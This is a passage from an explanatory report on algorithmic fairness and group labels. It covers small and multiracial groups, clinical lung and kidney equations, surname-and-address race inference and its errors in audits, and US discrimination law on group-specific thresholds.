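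No option was best in every case. When the models predicted employment, treating people marked "Other" as a separate group often gave the most accurate results for them, which makes sense if most of them are Hispanic. When the models predicted income, two of the fairness methods did better when the researchers moved people into the nearest group. Two other methods could not make predictions for a group that was absent from training. These results show that the social meaning of a category is not enough to predict which option will work, but they come from one state and one simple measure of similarity, so they do not establish which option is best in general.

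The researchers also varied how finely they divided Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, training models with one combined label, two labels, or more than ten, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Japanese. They checked the results for all the detailed groups. The detailed labels often did not produce the fairest results. For predicting long commutes, a method that had received only two labels produced the smallest gap in true positive rates between the detailed groups, about 3 percentage points. A model with many small groups may learn chance patterns in the data instead of real ones.

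Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using the finest available labels to check a model, even if its developers trained it on broader ones. They think group-specific thresholds may work better with detailed labels than a full model does, because each group adds only one or two numbers to estimate. But a threshold for the 20 members of C would still be estimated from 11 repayments.

Whether one group's records can substitute for another's also depends on what the model predicts. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained each model on the same number of people from a single group, then tested it on Black women. The table gives the area under the ROC curve.

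| Prediction | Trained on Black women | Trained on white women | Trained on Black men | Trained on white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Public health insurance | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Long commute | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

For income, the choice of training group made no clear difference. For commuting, a model trained on white men was much worse at ranking Black women. Training on a mix of records from Black men and white women largely solved the problem for insurance but not for commuting, although the results were noisy. A developer who plans to borrow records from a similar group can run this kind of test first, if the small group has enough members to test on.

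### Overlapping groups

All these options put each person in a single group. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and co-authors developed, lets people belong to several groups at once. It requires a score to be calibrated in every group on a chosen list, however much the groups overlap. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the list and $\alpha$ is the error that the lender will tolerate, the condition is

$$\bigl|\,E[\,Y - v \mid s(x) = v,\ x \in S\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every group } S \text{ in } \mathcal{C} \text{ and every score } v.$$

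In words, among the members of any listed group who receive a score of 60%, close to 60% must have the outcome.

Suppose another lender has 300 middle scorers in A, 30 of whom also belong to B. Of the 270 who belong only to A, 135 repay, and of the 30 who belong to both, 21 repay. The lender gives all 300 an estimate of 52%, which is correct for A as a whole. Middle scorers who belong only to B get 40%. The lender then checks the members of B who have an estimate of 52%. These are the 30 people who belong to both groups, and 70% of them repay, so the lender raises their estimate to 70% and checks again. The remaining 270 have an estimate of 52% and a repayment rate of 50%, which is close enough if the tolerance is 5 points.

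This example shows that the method can find an error for multiracial people even if the lender never lists "A and B" as a group. The process is also guaranteed to end. If a correction shifts the estimates for a share $w$ of the population by $\Delta$ and makes them right on average, the mean squared error of the predictions falls by $w\Delta^2$. The error cannot fall below zero, so the lender can make only a limited number of corrections above a given size.

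The method adds no information about groups with few records, however. The generic estimate for C is 45% and its observed rate is 55%, but a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance in a group of 20. A careful developer would leave the estimate alone until more records arrived. Somebody must also choose the list of groups. Listing non-binary people as their own group is consistent with how they define themselves, whereas listing them under both men and women would repeat the error that Wang warns about. Multicalibration also concerns only the accuracy of the score, so it does not determine which threshold to use.

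### Letting people choose

Another approach, called a participatory system, lets people decide whether to give a label. In its simplest form, a person can either supply all the requested labels and get a personalised prediction, or supply none and get one from the generic model. In more flexible versions, people can report some labels and withhold others, or answer one question at a time after learning how much each answer is likely to improve the prediction.

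The choice to withhold a label is useful when labels make predictions worse for some groups. In the sleep apnoea data, using age and sex raised the error rate for women over 60, so a woman in that group who knew this could withhold them. Checking the fair use conditions involves comparing the same error rates, but the developer decides how to act on the result. A participatory system also lets a non-binary patient decline to answer when a form offers only "male" and "female".

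But an informed choice requires a reliable estimate of what each label is worth, which small groups lack. The lender could tell the applicant from C that giving the label raises the estimate from 45% to 55%, but it would have to admit that the true figure might be 35%. Someone whose category is missing from the form can only choose the generic model.

Letting people choose how to answer also works less well when one answer is better for them than another. At the invented lender, middle scorers in A have an estimated repayment rate of 50% if they give their label and 45% if they do not, so they have a reason to give it. Those in B have 40% with the label and 45% without it, so they will withhold it. If everyone does this, only 40% of the applicants who withhold their label will repay, and a lender that notices will lower their estimate to 40%. Withholding the label will then reveal membership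 in B, and the lender will judge anyone who withholds it for another reason as if they belonged to B.

### The "other" lung equation

The 2012 lung equations include a fifth equation, called "Other", which laboratories can use for patients of mixed or unknown ancestry and for anyone outside the four main groups. It averages the predicted values for a white, a Black, a Northeast Asian and a Southeast Asian person of the same sex, age and height (Graham, Marcoux and colleagues, 2025, *Anomalous Differences Between the Global Lung Function Initiative 2023 and 2012*).

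The rule is easy to apply, but it uses the same four groups for everyone. The 47-year-old woman with an FEV1 of 2.0 litres had a predicted value of 2.53 litres by the equation for Black patients and 2.94 by the one for white patients. If she has one Black and one white parent, averaging those two equations would predict 2.74 litres and put her at 73% of normal. The "Other" equation also includes the two Asian groups, which are not part of her ancestry.

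The average also leaves out many people who took the test. According to *Reference Values for Spirometry in Moroccan Adults*, the Initiative had 97,759 usable records from healthy non-smokers but rejected 23,572 of them, almost a quarter, mainly because it could not combine them with other ethnic or geographic groups. The rejected records therefore did not affect any of the equations, including the one for people outside the main groups. The Initiative offered the composite as a stopgap and sought more data from places such as Africa, Latin America, Polynesia, India and the Arab countries.

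The stopgap works better for some patients than for others. *Global lung function initiative 2012 reference values for spirometry in Asian Americans* found that it fitted the lung volumes of Asian Americans adequately. The study suggests that it did so because Asian Americans are so varied, with more than twenty subgroups and many people of mixed race.

The "Other" equation fits less well in Cameroon. For boys aged 4 to 12, *Spirometric reference equations for Cameroonians aged 4 to 89 years* reports a predicted FEV1 of 1.49 litres from local data and 1.63 litres from the "Other" equation. A boy with average lung function for Cameroon would therefore score only 91% of the value that the "Other" equation predicts. The African American equation also predicted 1.49 litres, so the nearest group's equation was a better choice than the averaged one for this measurement. But as with the race-specific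 equations, a closer match to a group's average does not prove that an equation detects disease better.

Graham and colleagues go further and recommend "Other" for everybody, in place of the race-neutral GLI Global equation. GLI Global gives more weight to people from smaller groups, so that each group counts equally overall. But its developers used the same weights at every age, although the groups differ in age. White people, who have the highest predicted volumes, make up a growing share of the weighted data as adults get older. As a result, the predicted FVC for women over 78 and men over 91 is higher than the prediction for any of the four groups, which would be impossible if it were a true average of the four.

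This could affect how doctors track diseases such as pulmonary fibrosis, where they watch for unusually fast loss of lung volume. Between the ages of 65 and 95, the predicted yearly loss, as a share of lung volume, is 35% smaller for women and 26% smaller for men under GLI Global than under the 2012 equations, so doctors could mistake normal ageing for illness. Graham and colleagues make a strong case that the weights need correcting. But their study compares only the equations, so it provides no evidence that patients would do better if laboratories used "Other" for everyone.

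### Kidney estimates for multiracial patients

Doctors using the older kidney equations had to classify each patient as "Black" or "non-Black". All non-Black patients therefore shared one value, and most of the data behind it came from white people. The American Society of Nephrology (2021) reports that only 247 of the 5,504 people in the development data for the 2009 equation were Hispanic and 62 were Asian. In the study behind the 1999 equation, staff could record a participant's race as "other" or "unknown", but had no option for a multiracial person.

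Franks, in *Why should we eliminate the Black race coefficient from eGFR equations?*, asks which eGFR value a doctor should have used for Barack Obama, who had a Black father and a white mother. Doctors had no official answer, according to AJMC's *Flawed Racial Assumptions in eGFR Have Care Implications*. Many laboratories printed both values and left the decision to the doctor, who might guess from the patient's appearance.

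The choice could decide whether a patient joined the transplant list, as it did for the 59-year-old man whose eGFR was 18.0 without the race adjustment and 20.9 with it. A doctor might try to compromise by applying half of the adjustment, multiplying the unadjusted score by the square root of 1.159 instead of by 1.159. That gives 19.4, which is low enough for him to qualify. Franks cites research in which the difference in creatinine varied with the proportion of a person's African ancestry, which offers some support for a graded adjustment. But because the formula is based on only two categories, it cannot show that half the ancestry means half the effect.

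*Glomerular filtration rate estimated by the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration*, a Brazilian study of 1,279 people with type 1 diabetes, used DNA instead, applying the race adjustment to the 85 patients with at least 50% African ancestry. This avoids guessing from skin colour, but it still sets a sharp boundary, since a patient with 51% African ancestry gets the whole adjustment and one with 49% gets none.

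The 2021 equation removes the choice for new patients, whatever their ancestry. It also covers people who refuse to state their race, a group that *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in clinical practice*, a Brazilian consensus statement, says the older equations did not account for. Studies that evaluate new equations can still leave out small groups. *Performance of the 2021 Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate CKD-EPI Refit*, a study at a Texas hospital, excluded the 3,030 of its 78,472 eligible patients who were neither Black nor white, because there were relatively few of them.

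The question of who counts as Black came up again when the transplant network began to restore lost waiting time. OPTN's guidance for hospitals, *For professionals*, says that a candidate registered with several races may qualify if one of them is Black, but the hospital still needs old test results that show a delay. A hospital must correct a wrongly recorded race, but a candidate newly recorded as Black gets no extra time if nobody ever used the adjustment on them. This is a sensible rule for a remedy because it depends mainly on what doctors did to a patient and much less on whether the patient counts as Black.

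When Khazanchi and colleagues measured the policy's effect, they classified multiracial people differently than the policy did, placing them in the comparison group with white, Asian, Hispanic and other candidates, according to HCPLive (2026). Any multiracial candidates who received extra time would have raised that group's transplant rate, so the study may slightly understate how much the policy helped the people it was meant for.

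### Sex-based scores for transgender, intersex and non-binary patients

The race-free kidney equation still requires a patient's sex, and the recorded sex changes the estimate more than race did. At creatinine levels of 0.9 or more, the estimate for a man is about 34% higher than for a woman of the same age, compared with 15.9% for the old race adjustment. A 40-year-old with a creatinine level of 1.4 has an eGFR of 65 if the laboratory records them as male and 49 if it records them as female. Only the second estimate is low enough to count as chronic kidney disease if it persists for three months.

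Such estimates can affect income as well as treatment. The National Academies examined the question at the request of the US Social Security Administration, which uses eGFR in deciding whether people with kidney disease qualify for disability benefits.

A transgender man belongs in the category "man" on a form with two genders. But the kidney function equation uses sex as a stand-in for muscle, and his body may not match the average for either sex. Testosterone treatment tends to build muscle, which raises creatinine. The value for women may therefore give a better estimate before treatment, and the value for men may give a better one after several years. *A Holistic Framework for the Evaluation of Kidney Function* (2024) states that nobody knows whether sex assigned at birth or gender identity gives the more accurate result.

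Turino Miranda and colleagues (2024) studied transgender and gender-diverse people taking hormones. They estimated each person's glomerular filtration rate (GFR), a measure of kidney function, with seven equations. They used each equation twice, once with the sex assigned at birth and once with a binary gender identity, and compared both results with measured GFR. This is the right kind of comparison because it tests the label against the quantity doctors want to know.

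The best label may also differ between tests. Lung volume depends heavily on chest size, and hormones taken in adulthood probably change chest size much less than they change muscle. The same transgender man might therefore get more accurate results from the women's equation for lung function and the men's equation for kidney function. A hospital that stores one value for sex and sends it to every calculator cannot use different labels for different tests.

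A non-binary patient's gender identity does not determine which equation to use, so a doctor has to use the sex assigned at birth, calculate both values or average them. Sex assigned at birth may also be a poor guide to hormones and muscle in intersex patients, whose sex characteristics vary from the typical male or female pattern. The average for the 40-year-old is 57, which falls below the threshold for kidney disease, but averaging does not make the estimate correct. The doctor does not need to choose between the two values if they lead to the same treatment. If they fall on opposite sides of an important threshold, the doctor can order a direct measurement of GFR, which doesn't require a sex label.

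## What happens when labels are missing, wrong or inferred?

Some of the hypothetical lender's files do not record whether the applicant belongs to group A or B. The lender can ignore group membership for these applicants, ask them, or use an inferred label, which is a guess at the person's group based on other data. This choice affects their loans and any later check on whether the lender treats the groups fairly.

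### Why are labels missing?

The law often stops organisations from asking people for group labels. American lenders generally may not ask about an applicant's race, religion or sex, except for home mortgages or when testing their own compliance (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2024, *Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics*). Most US states also do not ask voters for their race at registration, according to *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026).

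Companies also avoid collecting data on race even when the law might allow it. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people who work on or near algorithmic fairness, mostly at technology companies. Nearly every company that collected its own data had users' age and gender, but few had their race outside hiring, healthcare and some financial services. European privacy law gives race special protection, and many companies preferred to avoid the risk of collecting it. Their privacy teams also questioned whether they needed the data.

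Other labels are missing because people decline to give them or because records are inconsistent. Random gaps would do little harm to averages, but *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) considers randomness nearly impossible when job applicants volunteer their data. If better-educated applicants answer more often, and education fully explains who answers, an analyst can give extra weight to the less-educated people who did answer. That correction fails if people withhold their group because of which group it is. Jiang and colleagues expect this from people who know that others treat their group unfairly.

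Suppose the lender approves everyone with a middle or high score, which is 65% of A and 42.5% of B, and then asks all applicants which group they belong to. Everyone answers except half of the rejected applicants in B. Among those in B who answer, about 60% got loans, so the gap between the groups appears to be about 5 percentage points instead of 22.5.

### Guessing race from a surname and an address

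The standard American way to infer race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Elliott and colleagues published in 2009. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, adopted it to look for discrimination in car loans and other credit. CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes a procedure with three main parts:

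1. The analyst looks up the surname in a Census Bureau table that gives the share of people with that name in each group. In the 2000 census, 73% of people named Smith were White. In 2020, 91% of people named Garcia were Hispanic, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026).
2. The analyst finds the small census area that contains the address and looks up its racial composition.
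3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, combines the two.

For a person with surname $s$ in area $g$, the probability of belonging to group $r$ is

$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(r \mid g)\,/\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(r' \mid g)\,/\,P(r')}.$$

The surname and area figures both reflect the group's share of the whole population, $P(r)$, so dividing by $P(r)$ avoids counting that share twice.

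In the invented lender's city, A and B each make up half of the population. The north is 80% A and the south is 20% A. Of the people who share one applicant's surname, 60% are members of A.

| Applicant lives in | Term for A | Term for B | Probability of belonging to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.6 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.96 | 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.16 | 0.96 / 1.12 = 86% |
| South | 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.24 | 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.64 | 0.24 / 0.88 = 27% |

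The formula assumes that, within each group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) points out that this assumption can fail. Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese Americans often have different surnames and live in different places, but the census table puts them all under "Asian".

### When the neighbourhood decides the loan

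Middle scorers repay 50% of the time in A and 40% in B. If a middle scorer belongs to A with probability $p$, the expected chance of repayment is

$$0.5p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.1p.$$

A lender that breaks even at a 44% repayment rate should therefore accept the applicant when $p$ is at least 0.4. The applicant in the table has an expected repayment rate of 48.6% in the north and 42.7% in the south, so they would get the loan in the north but not in the south. This happens even though where people live has no effect of its own on repayment, as in the earlier example with the two halves of the city.

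The same thing happens with any surname whose share of A members is between about 14% and 73%. Only a surname more closely tied to one group can outweigh the address. If the surname is missing from the census table, analysts often substitute the population average, which cancels out of the formula, so the estimate depends only on the address.

The table lists only surnames that at least 100 people have, and covers about 90% of Americans. Dasanaike and Imai found that 16% to 18% of Asian voters in Florida and North Carolina had unlisted surnames, as did 10% to 12% of Hispanic voters and 6% to 11% of white voters. They improved the guesses for these people with a model that estimates a rare name's racial make-up from similar names, and the best version of the model used the full name.

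### Whose race does the method get wrong?

BISG infers most people's race correctly. *STRATA* (2025) reports an error rate of 15.1% among Florida voters. But accuracy differs between racial groups, and between men and women within each group. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested a version of BISG that also uses first names, using data on voters in six southern states that record race. The table shows how often a person's most likely group matched the race they reported.

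| Reported race | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Hispanic | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| Black | 76.0% | 77.8% |
| Asian | 64.8% | 55.2% |

Marriage explains much of the difference in accuracy between men and women. When a woman takes the surname of a husband of another race, the guess about her race partly reflects his. Dasanaike checked this with North Carolina women who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who had the same new surname. The method correctly identified only 10.9% of the Hispanic women and 13.5% of the Asian women with their new surnames, compared with 50.6% and 40.1% with their earlier ones.

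The method is weakest for small and mixed groups. When the CFPB tested it on 190,435 mortgage applications, the area under the ROC curve was at least 0.94 for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, but only 0.68 for American Indians and Alaska Natives and for multiracial people.

A method can also have high overall accuracy and still miss many members of a minority. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), Xin, Hooker and Huang inferred the race of about 1.85 million North Carolina voters. Their method labelled 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% as White. They used ZIP codes, while Dasanaike used much smaller census blocks, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results for Black voters.

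### How guessed labels distort a measured gap

Suppose an auditor labels all the lender's northern applicants A and all its southern applicants B, so that a fifth of the people under each label belong to the other group. When the lender approves everyone with a middle or high score, the approval rate appears to be 60.5% in A and 47% in B. The measured gap is 13.5 points, although the real one is 22.5. If $e_A$ is the share of people labelled A who belong to B, and $e_B$ is the share of people labelled B who belong to A, then

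$$\text{measured gap} = \text{real gap} \times (1 - e_A - e_B).$$

Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, prove the equivalent result for guesses based on names within a single area. It holds even if the analyst knows the exact probability for every name, because the error comes from assigning each person to their most likely group. The proof assumes that, among people of the same race in the same area, names are unrelated to the outcome.

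When labels are inferred, it often helps to keep the probabilities for each group instead of giving each person a single label. When Chasalow and colleagues assigned every Florida voter to the most likely group, they overestimated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points. When they added up the probabilities instead, they underestimated it by 1.4 points. But the probabilities can be wrong for people who differ from their neighbours. In the CFPB's mortgage data, the Black share of applicants was 7.5% when estimated from the probabilities, compared with a reported 6.2%.

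Inferred labels can also exaggerate a gap. Xin and colleagues matched voters to car insurance quotes for a standard driver, which varied only by ZIP code, age and sex. The average monthly premium was $2.66 higher for Black voters than for White voters when race was self-reported, and $3.42 higher when it was inferred. Mixing up the groups would by itself have reduced the gap to $1.71, but the errors also depended on where people lived. The inference method tends to assign people to the largest group in their area, so the people it labelled Black came disproportionately from areas with many Black residents, where premiums were higher. The measured gaps for Hispanic and Asian voters shrank slightly when race was inferred.

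This study is a hard test for inferred labels because the address affects both the inferred group and the price. The problem might be smaller at a bank that charges the same rates everywhere. Still, an auditor who sees only inferred labels cannot assume the real gap is at least as large as the measured one.

A newer method, BIRDiE, uses the probabilities and corrects for their errors, but it too assumes that surnames have no further connection with the outcome. Dasanaike found that married surnames break this assumption, because women who marry men of another race and take their names differ politically from other women of their own race. Among Asian voters, BIRDiE nearly doubled the estimated difference in party registration between men and women. Using a woman's maiden name, or leaving out the surname if the maiden name was unknown, removed much of the error.

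### Can wrong labels still make a system fairer?

Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, asked when the equalised odds correction of Hardt and colleagues still helps if the labels in its training records are wrong. They prove that it cannot make the gap in either error rate larger under two conditions:

- Among people with the same outcome and the same true group, errors in the labels are unrelated to the original prediction.
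- For each outcome, the shares of wrong labels in the two groups add up to no more than 100%, and neither group's labels are all wrong.

A correction based on group labels can still go in the right direction when many of the labels are wrong, provided the errors are random. Such errors make the groups look more alike than they are, so the correction is too small.

The invented lender illustrates this for equal opportunity, which is simpler. When it approves middle and high scorers, it lends to 90% of the people in A who would repay and 70% of those in B. If a random fifth of the labels in each group are wrong, the rates appear to be 87% and 76%. To close the apparent gap, the lender would also approve a random 48% of the low scorers labelled B. If it then applies this rule to applicants whose true group it knows, B's rate rises to 84% and the real gap shrinks from 20 points to 6.

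The result is very different if the errors depend on the score. Suppose a fifth of B's repayers again have the wrong label, but all 60 of those listed as members of A come from B's 90 low-scoring repayers. Every other repayer's label is correct. The rates now appear to be 80.4% in A (450 of 560) and 87.5% in B (210 of 240), so A seems to need help. Closing this gap requires approving 40 of the 110 low-scoring repayers labelled A, so the lender approves a random 36% of A's low scorers. A's true rate then rises to 94%, and the real gap widens to 24 points.

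Awasthi and colleagues think the first condition is plausible when someone guesses race from surnames and predicts creditworthiness from income. It is less plausible when the applicant's address helps determine both the guess and the credit score. They also assume the lender knows each new applicant's true group, so their guarantee does not cover a lender that has to guess it.

### Methods that use partial or predicted labels

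Several recent methods are designed for data with few group labels. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) compresses a large training set into a few artificial examples without losing the smaller groups. The researchers hid between 25% and 95% of the group labels, sorted similar examples into clusters, and gave each cluster the most common group label remaining in it. Accuracy and fairness generally fell as they hid more labels, but the results were still less biased than with ordinary compression.

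Jiang and colleagues keep a probability for each missing label instead of rounding it, and their model also estimates how often members of each group withhold their label. They noticed that a model trained both to guess the labels and to be fair can appear fairer by changing its guesses about who belongs to which group, so they prevent the fairness goal from influencing those guesses. In their tests, their method balanced accuracy and fairness better than earlier methods.

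*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) is the most direct test of group-specific thresholds with predicted labels. Its image classifiers return a set of possible answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. With one threshold for all groups, the sets from one model included the right answer for 89% of all bird pictures but only 51% of those showing waterbirds on land. Separate thresholds for each group raised that figure to 85%.

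The researchers then used predictions in place of the known background of each bird picture and the recorded sex of each person in a set of celebrity photographs. In 30 of 34 combinations of model and training method, the worst-served group's rate stayed within 2 percentage points of the result with true labels. One of the three scoring methods they tried was less reliable and fell outside that margin in 9 of the 34 combinations.

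These results are encouraging, but the labels were unusually easy to predict, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.945 and 0.999. One of the failures occurred even with near-perfect prediction, at 0.999. A lender that has to guess race from names and addresses would usually have much less reliable labels.

### Using inferred labels to audit or to decide

An audit uses inferred labels to estimate how a system treats whole groups. If the auditor mislabels one person, the measured gap between groups changes slightly, but that person's loan stays the same. When a lender is not allowed to ask about race, such an audit may be the only practical way to look for discrimination. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used inferred labels in a series of car loan cases. In the first, in 2013, the CFPB and the Department of Justice ordered Ally Bank to pay $80 million to borrowers.

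Critics, including Republican staff in Congress, called the CFPB's approach "junk science". That goes too far, since the method sorted the four largest groups well in the mortgage data, but the objection has some merit when a penalty depends on the size of a gap. Xin and colleagues recommend treating such an audit as a diagnostic tool rather than a definitive measure of discrimination. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) argues that auditors should also report how much their results normally vary, so that readers can tell whether missing labels changed the conclusion.

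People may also object to having their group inferred. Andrus and colleagues found that companies often disapproved of inferring race, partly because users might not know about it and might have a legal right to see the result. One of the newest methods, from Chasalow and colleagues, infers groups from lists of typical names, which a language model can write. They tested it on the religious sects of Lebanese voters. The method could help researchers find discrimination in countries without name tables, but it could also help someone who wants to discriminate. Alternatively, a trusted third party could hold self-reported labels and run the audit without sharing the labels with the company.

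Using inferred labels can improve decisions about individuals on average. The invented lender earns 56 on each repaid loan and loses 44 on each default. If it must treat all 600 middle scorers alike, it lends to all of them and earns 600. If it infers their group from their address alone, it lends only in the north and earns 1,200. With true labels, it would earn 1,800. A lender that wanted to help group B could also use inferred labels to offer its members a lower threshold.

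Guessing people's group wrongly can harm them. When the lender accepts middle scorers only from the north, it refuses 60 members of A in the south whom it would have approved if it had known their group. It also lends to 60 members of B in the north whom it would otherwise have refused. A lower threshold for a disadvantaged group would miss some of the people it was meant for, such as a Hispanic woman who took the surname Smith when she married. She might never learn that she had been mislabeled, and so could not correct the error.

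Octadion and colleagues would let an organisation use predicted group labels only if it already lawfully holds the real attribute, or if it is auditing its own system and the audit never affects a decision about an individual. Otherwise, they recommend asking people for their group, with their consent. This is a sensible default for loans, where a wrong guess can cost someone money and asking is technically easy, though the law may forbid lenders from asking.

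Lenders can also use inferred labels without guessing any new applicant's group. They can infer the groups of past applicants, use those guesses to compare the fairness of two formulas that don't take group as an input, and apply the one they choose to everyone. Wrong guesses may still lead them to choose the less fair formula, so they should first check the inference method on a sample of people who have reported their own group.

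## When does the law allow a decision to depend on a group label?

If the invented lender were a real American bank, and A and B were racial groups, giving the two groups different thresholds would usually be illegal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction. It has an exception for special programmes that serve disadvantaged borrowers, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to narrow that exception in November 2025. Employers, courts, universities and hospitals are subject to other laws, most of which are stricter about a label that affects someone's result than about one that only helps developers build or check a model.

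### Two kinds of discrimination and two levels of scrutiny

An employer that sets different thresholds by race risks a claim of disparate treatment (intentional discrimination), even if it means to help. The US Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact claims, which do not require intent, in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power used a high school diploma and two general tests to select people for its better jobs. In North Carolina, where the company operated, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. The company had no evidence that the diploma or the tests predicted how well people did the work.

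Congress wrote this principle into the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Act's purposes, as listed in the text published by the EEOC, the federal agency for job discrimination, include codifying the concepts of "business necessity" and "job related" from *Griggs*. A worker must first show that a practice excludes one group much more than another. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have worked as well with a smaller gap. Federal guidelines from 1978 set a rough test for the first step, which is whether one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. If the invented lender were hiring, its rates of 42.5% and 65% would fail this test, because the first is about 65% of the second.

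The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection also limits governments. When a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it. For sex, they apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important aim and a rule substantially related to it. Wang points out that the same attribute-aware algorithm may therefore be legal for one characteristic and illegal for another. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 extends the limits on race to private organisations that receive federal money, including most hospitals and universities.

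An accurate generalisation can fail even the easier test. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down the Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at a younger age than men. Police had arrested about 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women. The men's rate was eleven times as high, but the Court thought 2% was far too low to justify restricting all young men.

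### Scoring job applicants against their own group

From 1981, the US Department of Labor encouraged state job centres to score the General Aptitude Test Battery separately by group. Staff converted each person's score to a percentile within their own group (Black, Hispanic or "other"), then referred people to employers by percentile. The practice became known as within-group scoring or race-norming.

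Suppose scores in groups A and B follow bell curves with averages of 100 and 85, each with a standard deviation of 15. A person who scores 100 is at the 50th percentile in A but the 84th in B. If an employer takes the top 20% of each group, the cutoff on the original scale is about 113 for A and 98 for B. Within-group scoring is therefore the same as using group-specific thresholds that produce statistical parity.

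The Justice Department objected to the practice in 1986. A National Research Council committee defended it in *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989). The committee argued that the groups differed much less in job performance than in test scores, so a single cutoff would reject a larger share of capable Black and Hispanic workers than of capable white ones. This argument resembles the later case for equal opportunity.

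Congress rejected this argument in the 1991 Act. Under the U.S. Code (2011), an employer may not change people's scores on job tests, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban covers adjustments made for accuracy as well as for equality. It does not mention labels used to design a test, and lawyers can dispute whether every automated hiring score is a "test".

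Courts have been more flexible about physical differences between the sexes. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14, and Jay Bauer failed after doing 29. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled that an employer can set different fitness standards for men and women if they are equally hard for each sex to meet. This argument is hard to extend to race or to a written test.

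### The New Haven promotion exam

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters written and oral exams for promotion. For the rank of lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. All ten people eligible for the open posts were white. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact claim, and a group of white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

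The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) by five votes to four. It held that discarding the exam results because of the successful candidates' race was disparate treatment. To justify doing so, the city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost a disparate impact case. The gap in pass rates was not enough, and the city also needed evidence that the exam was not job-related or that the city had refused an equally good alternative.

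One proposed alternative was to count the oral exam for 70% of the total score instead of 40%, which would have brought three Black candidates into consideration. The Court found no evidence that this weighting was equally valid, and said that switching to it after the exam might have broken the 1991 ban on altering scores. But it also said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair chance.

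The same change of weights might therefore be legal before an exam and illegal after it. This favours using group labels while developing a machine-learning model, before applicants have results to lose. The distinction is less clear for a model in continuous use, because an employer that corrects a gap in this year's results can reasonably say it is designing next year's test.

### Sex in a sentencing score

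Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge who sentenced him to prison had seen his COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that using the scores to sentence him violated his right to due process, partly because COMPAS took sex into account.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of sex in COMPAS risk scores because it "promotes accuracy". The two sides agreed that men reoffend more often than women but disagreed about how COMPAS took this into account, and its maker kept the method secret. The court also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It required the scores to come with written warnings, including one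 that some studies had raised concerns about the treatment of minority defendants.

The ruling gives only limited support to sex-specific scores, because Loomis did not claim a violation of equal protection and the court never applied intermediate scrutiny. Sonja Starr, in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014), argues that such scores should fail that test because they punish individuals for the average behaviour of their group. A state could reply that a sex-neutral score overstates women's risk. That reply is stronger than Oklahoma's defence of its beer law, because the difference in reoffending between men and women affects a large share of the people scored.

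### Race in university admissions

In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The majority opinion included a comparison similar to the complaint about the invented lender. At Harvard, a Black applicant in the fourth-lowest tenth by academic record had a 12.8% chance of admission, compared with 12.7% for an Asian American applicant in the top tenth.

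The Court held that the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for judges to measure. It also objected to the racial categories, which combined South and East Asians as "Asian" and did not clearly cover applicants from the Middle East. Because places were limited, favoring some applicants reduced the chances of others. Universities may still consider what applicants write about how race affected their lives.

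After this ruling, a public body or a federally funded university would find it very hard to defend a lower threshold for one race. A formula that adds points for diversity, like the one Nilforoshan and colleagues describe, has the same problem. Stating the size of the bonus openly does not help, since the Court struck down an automatic 20-point bonus at the University of Michigan in 2003.

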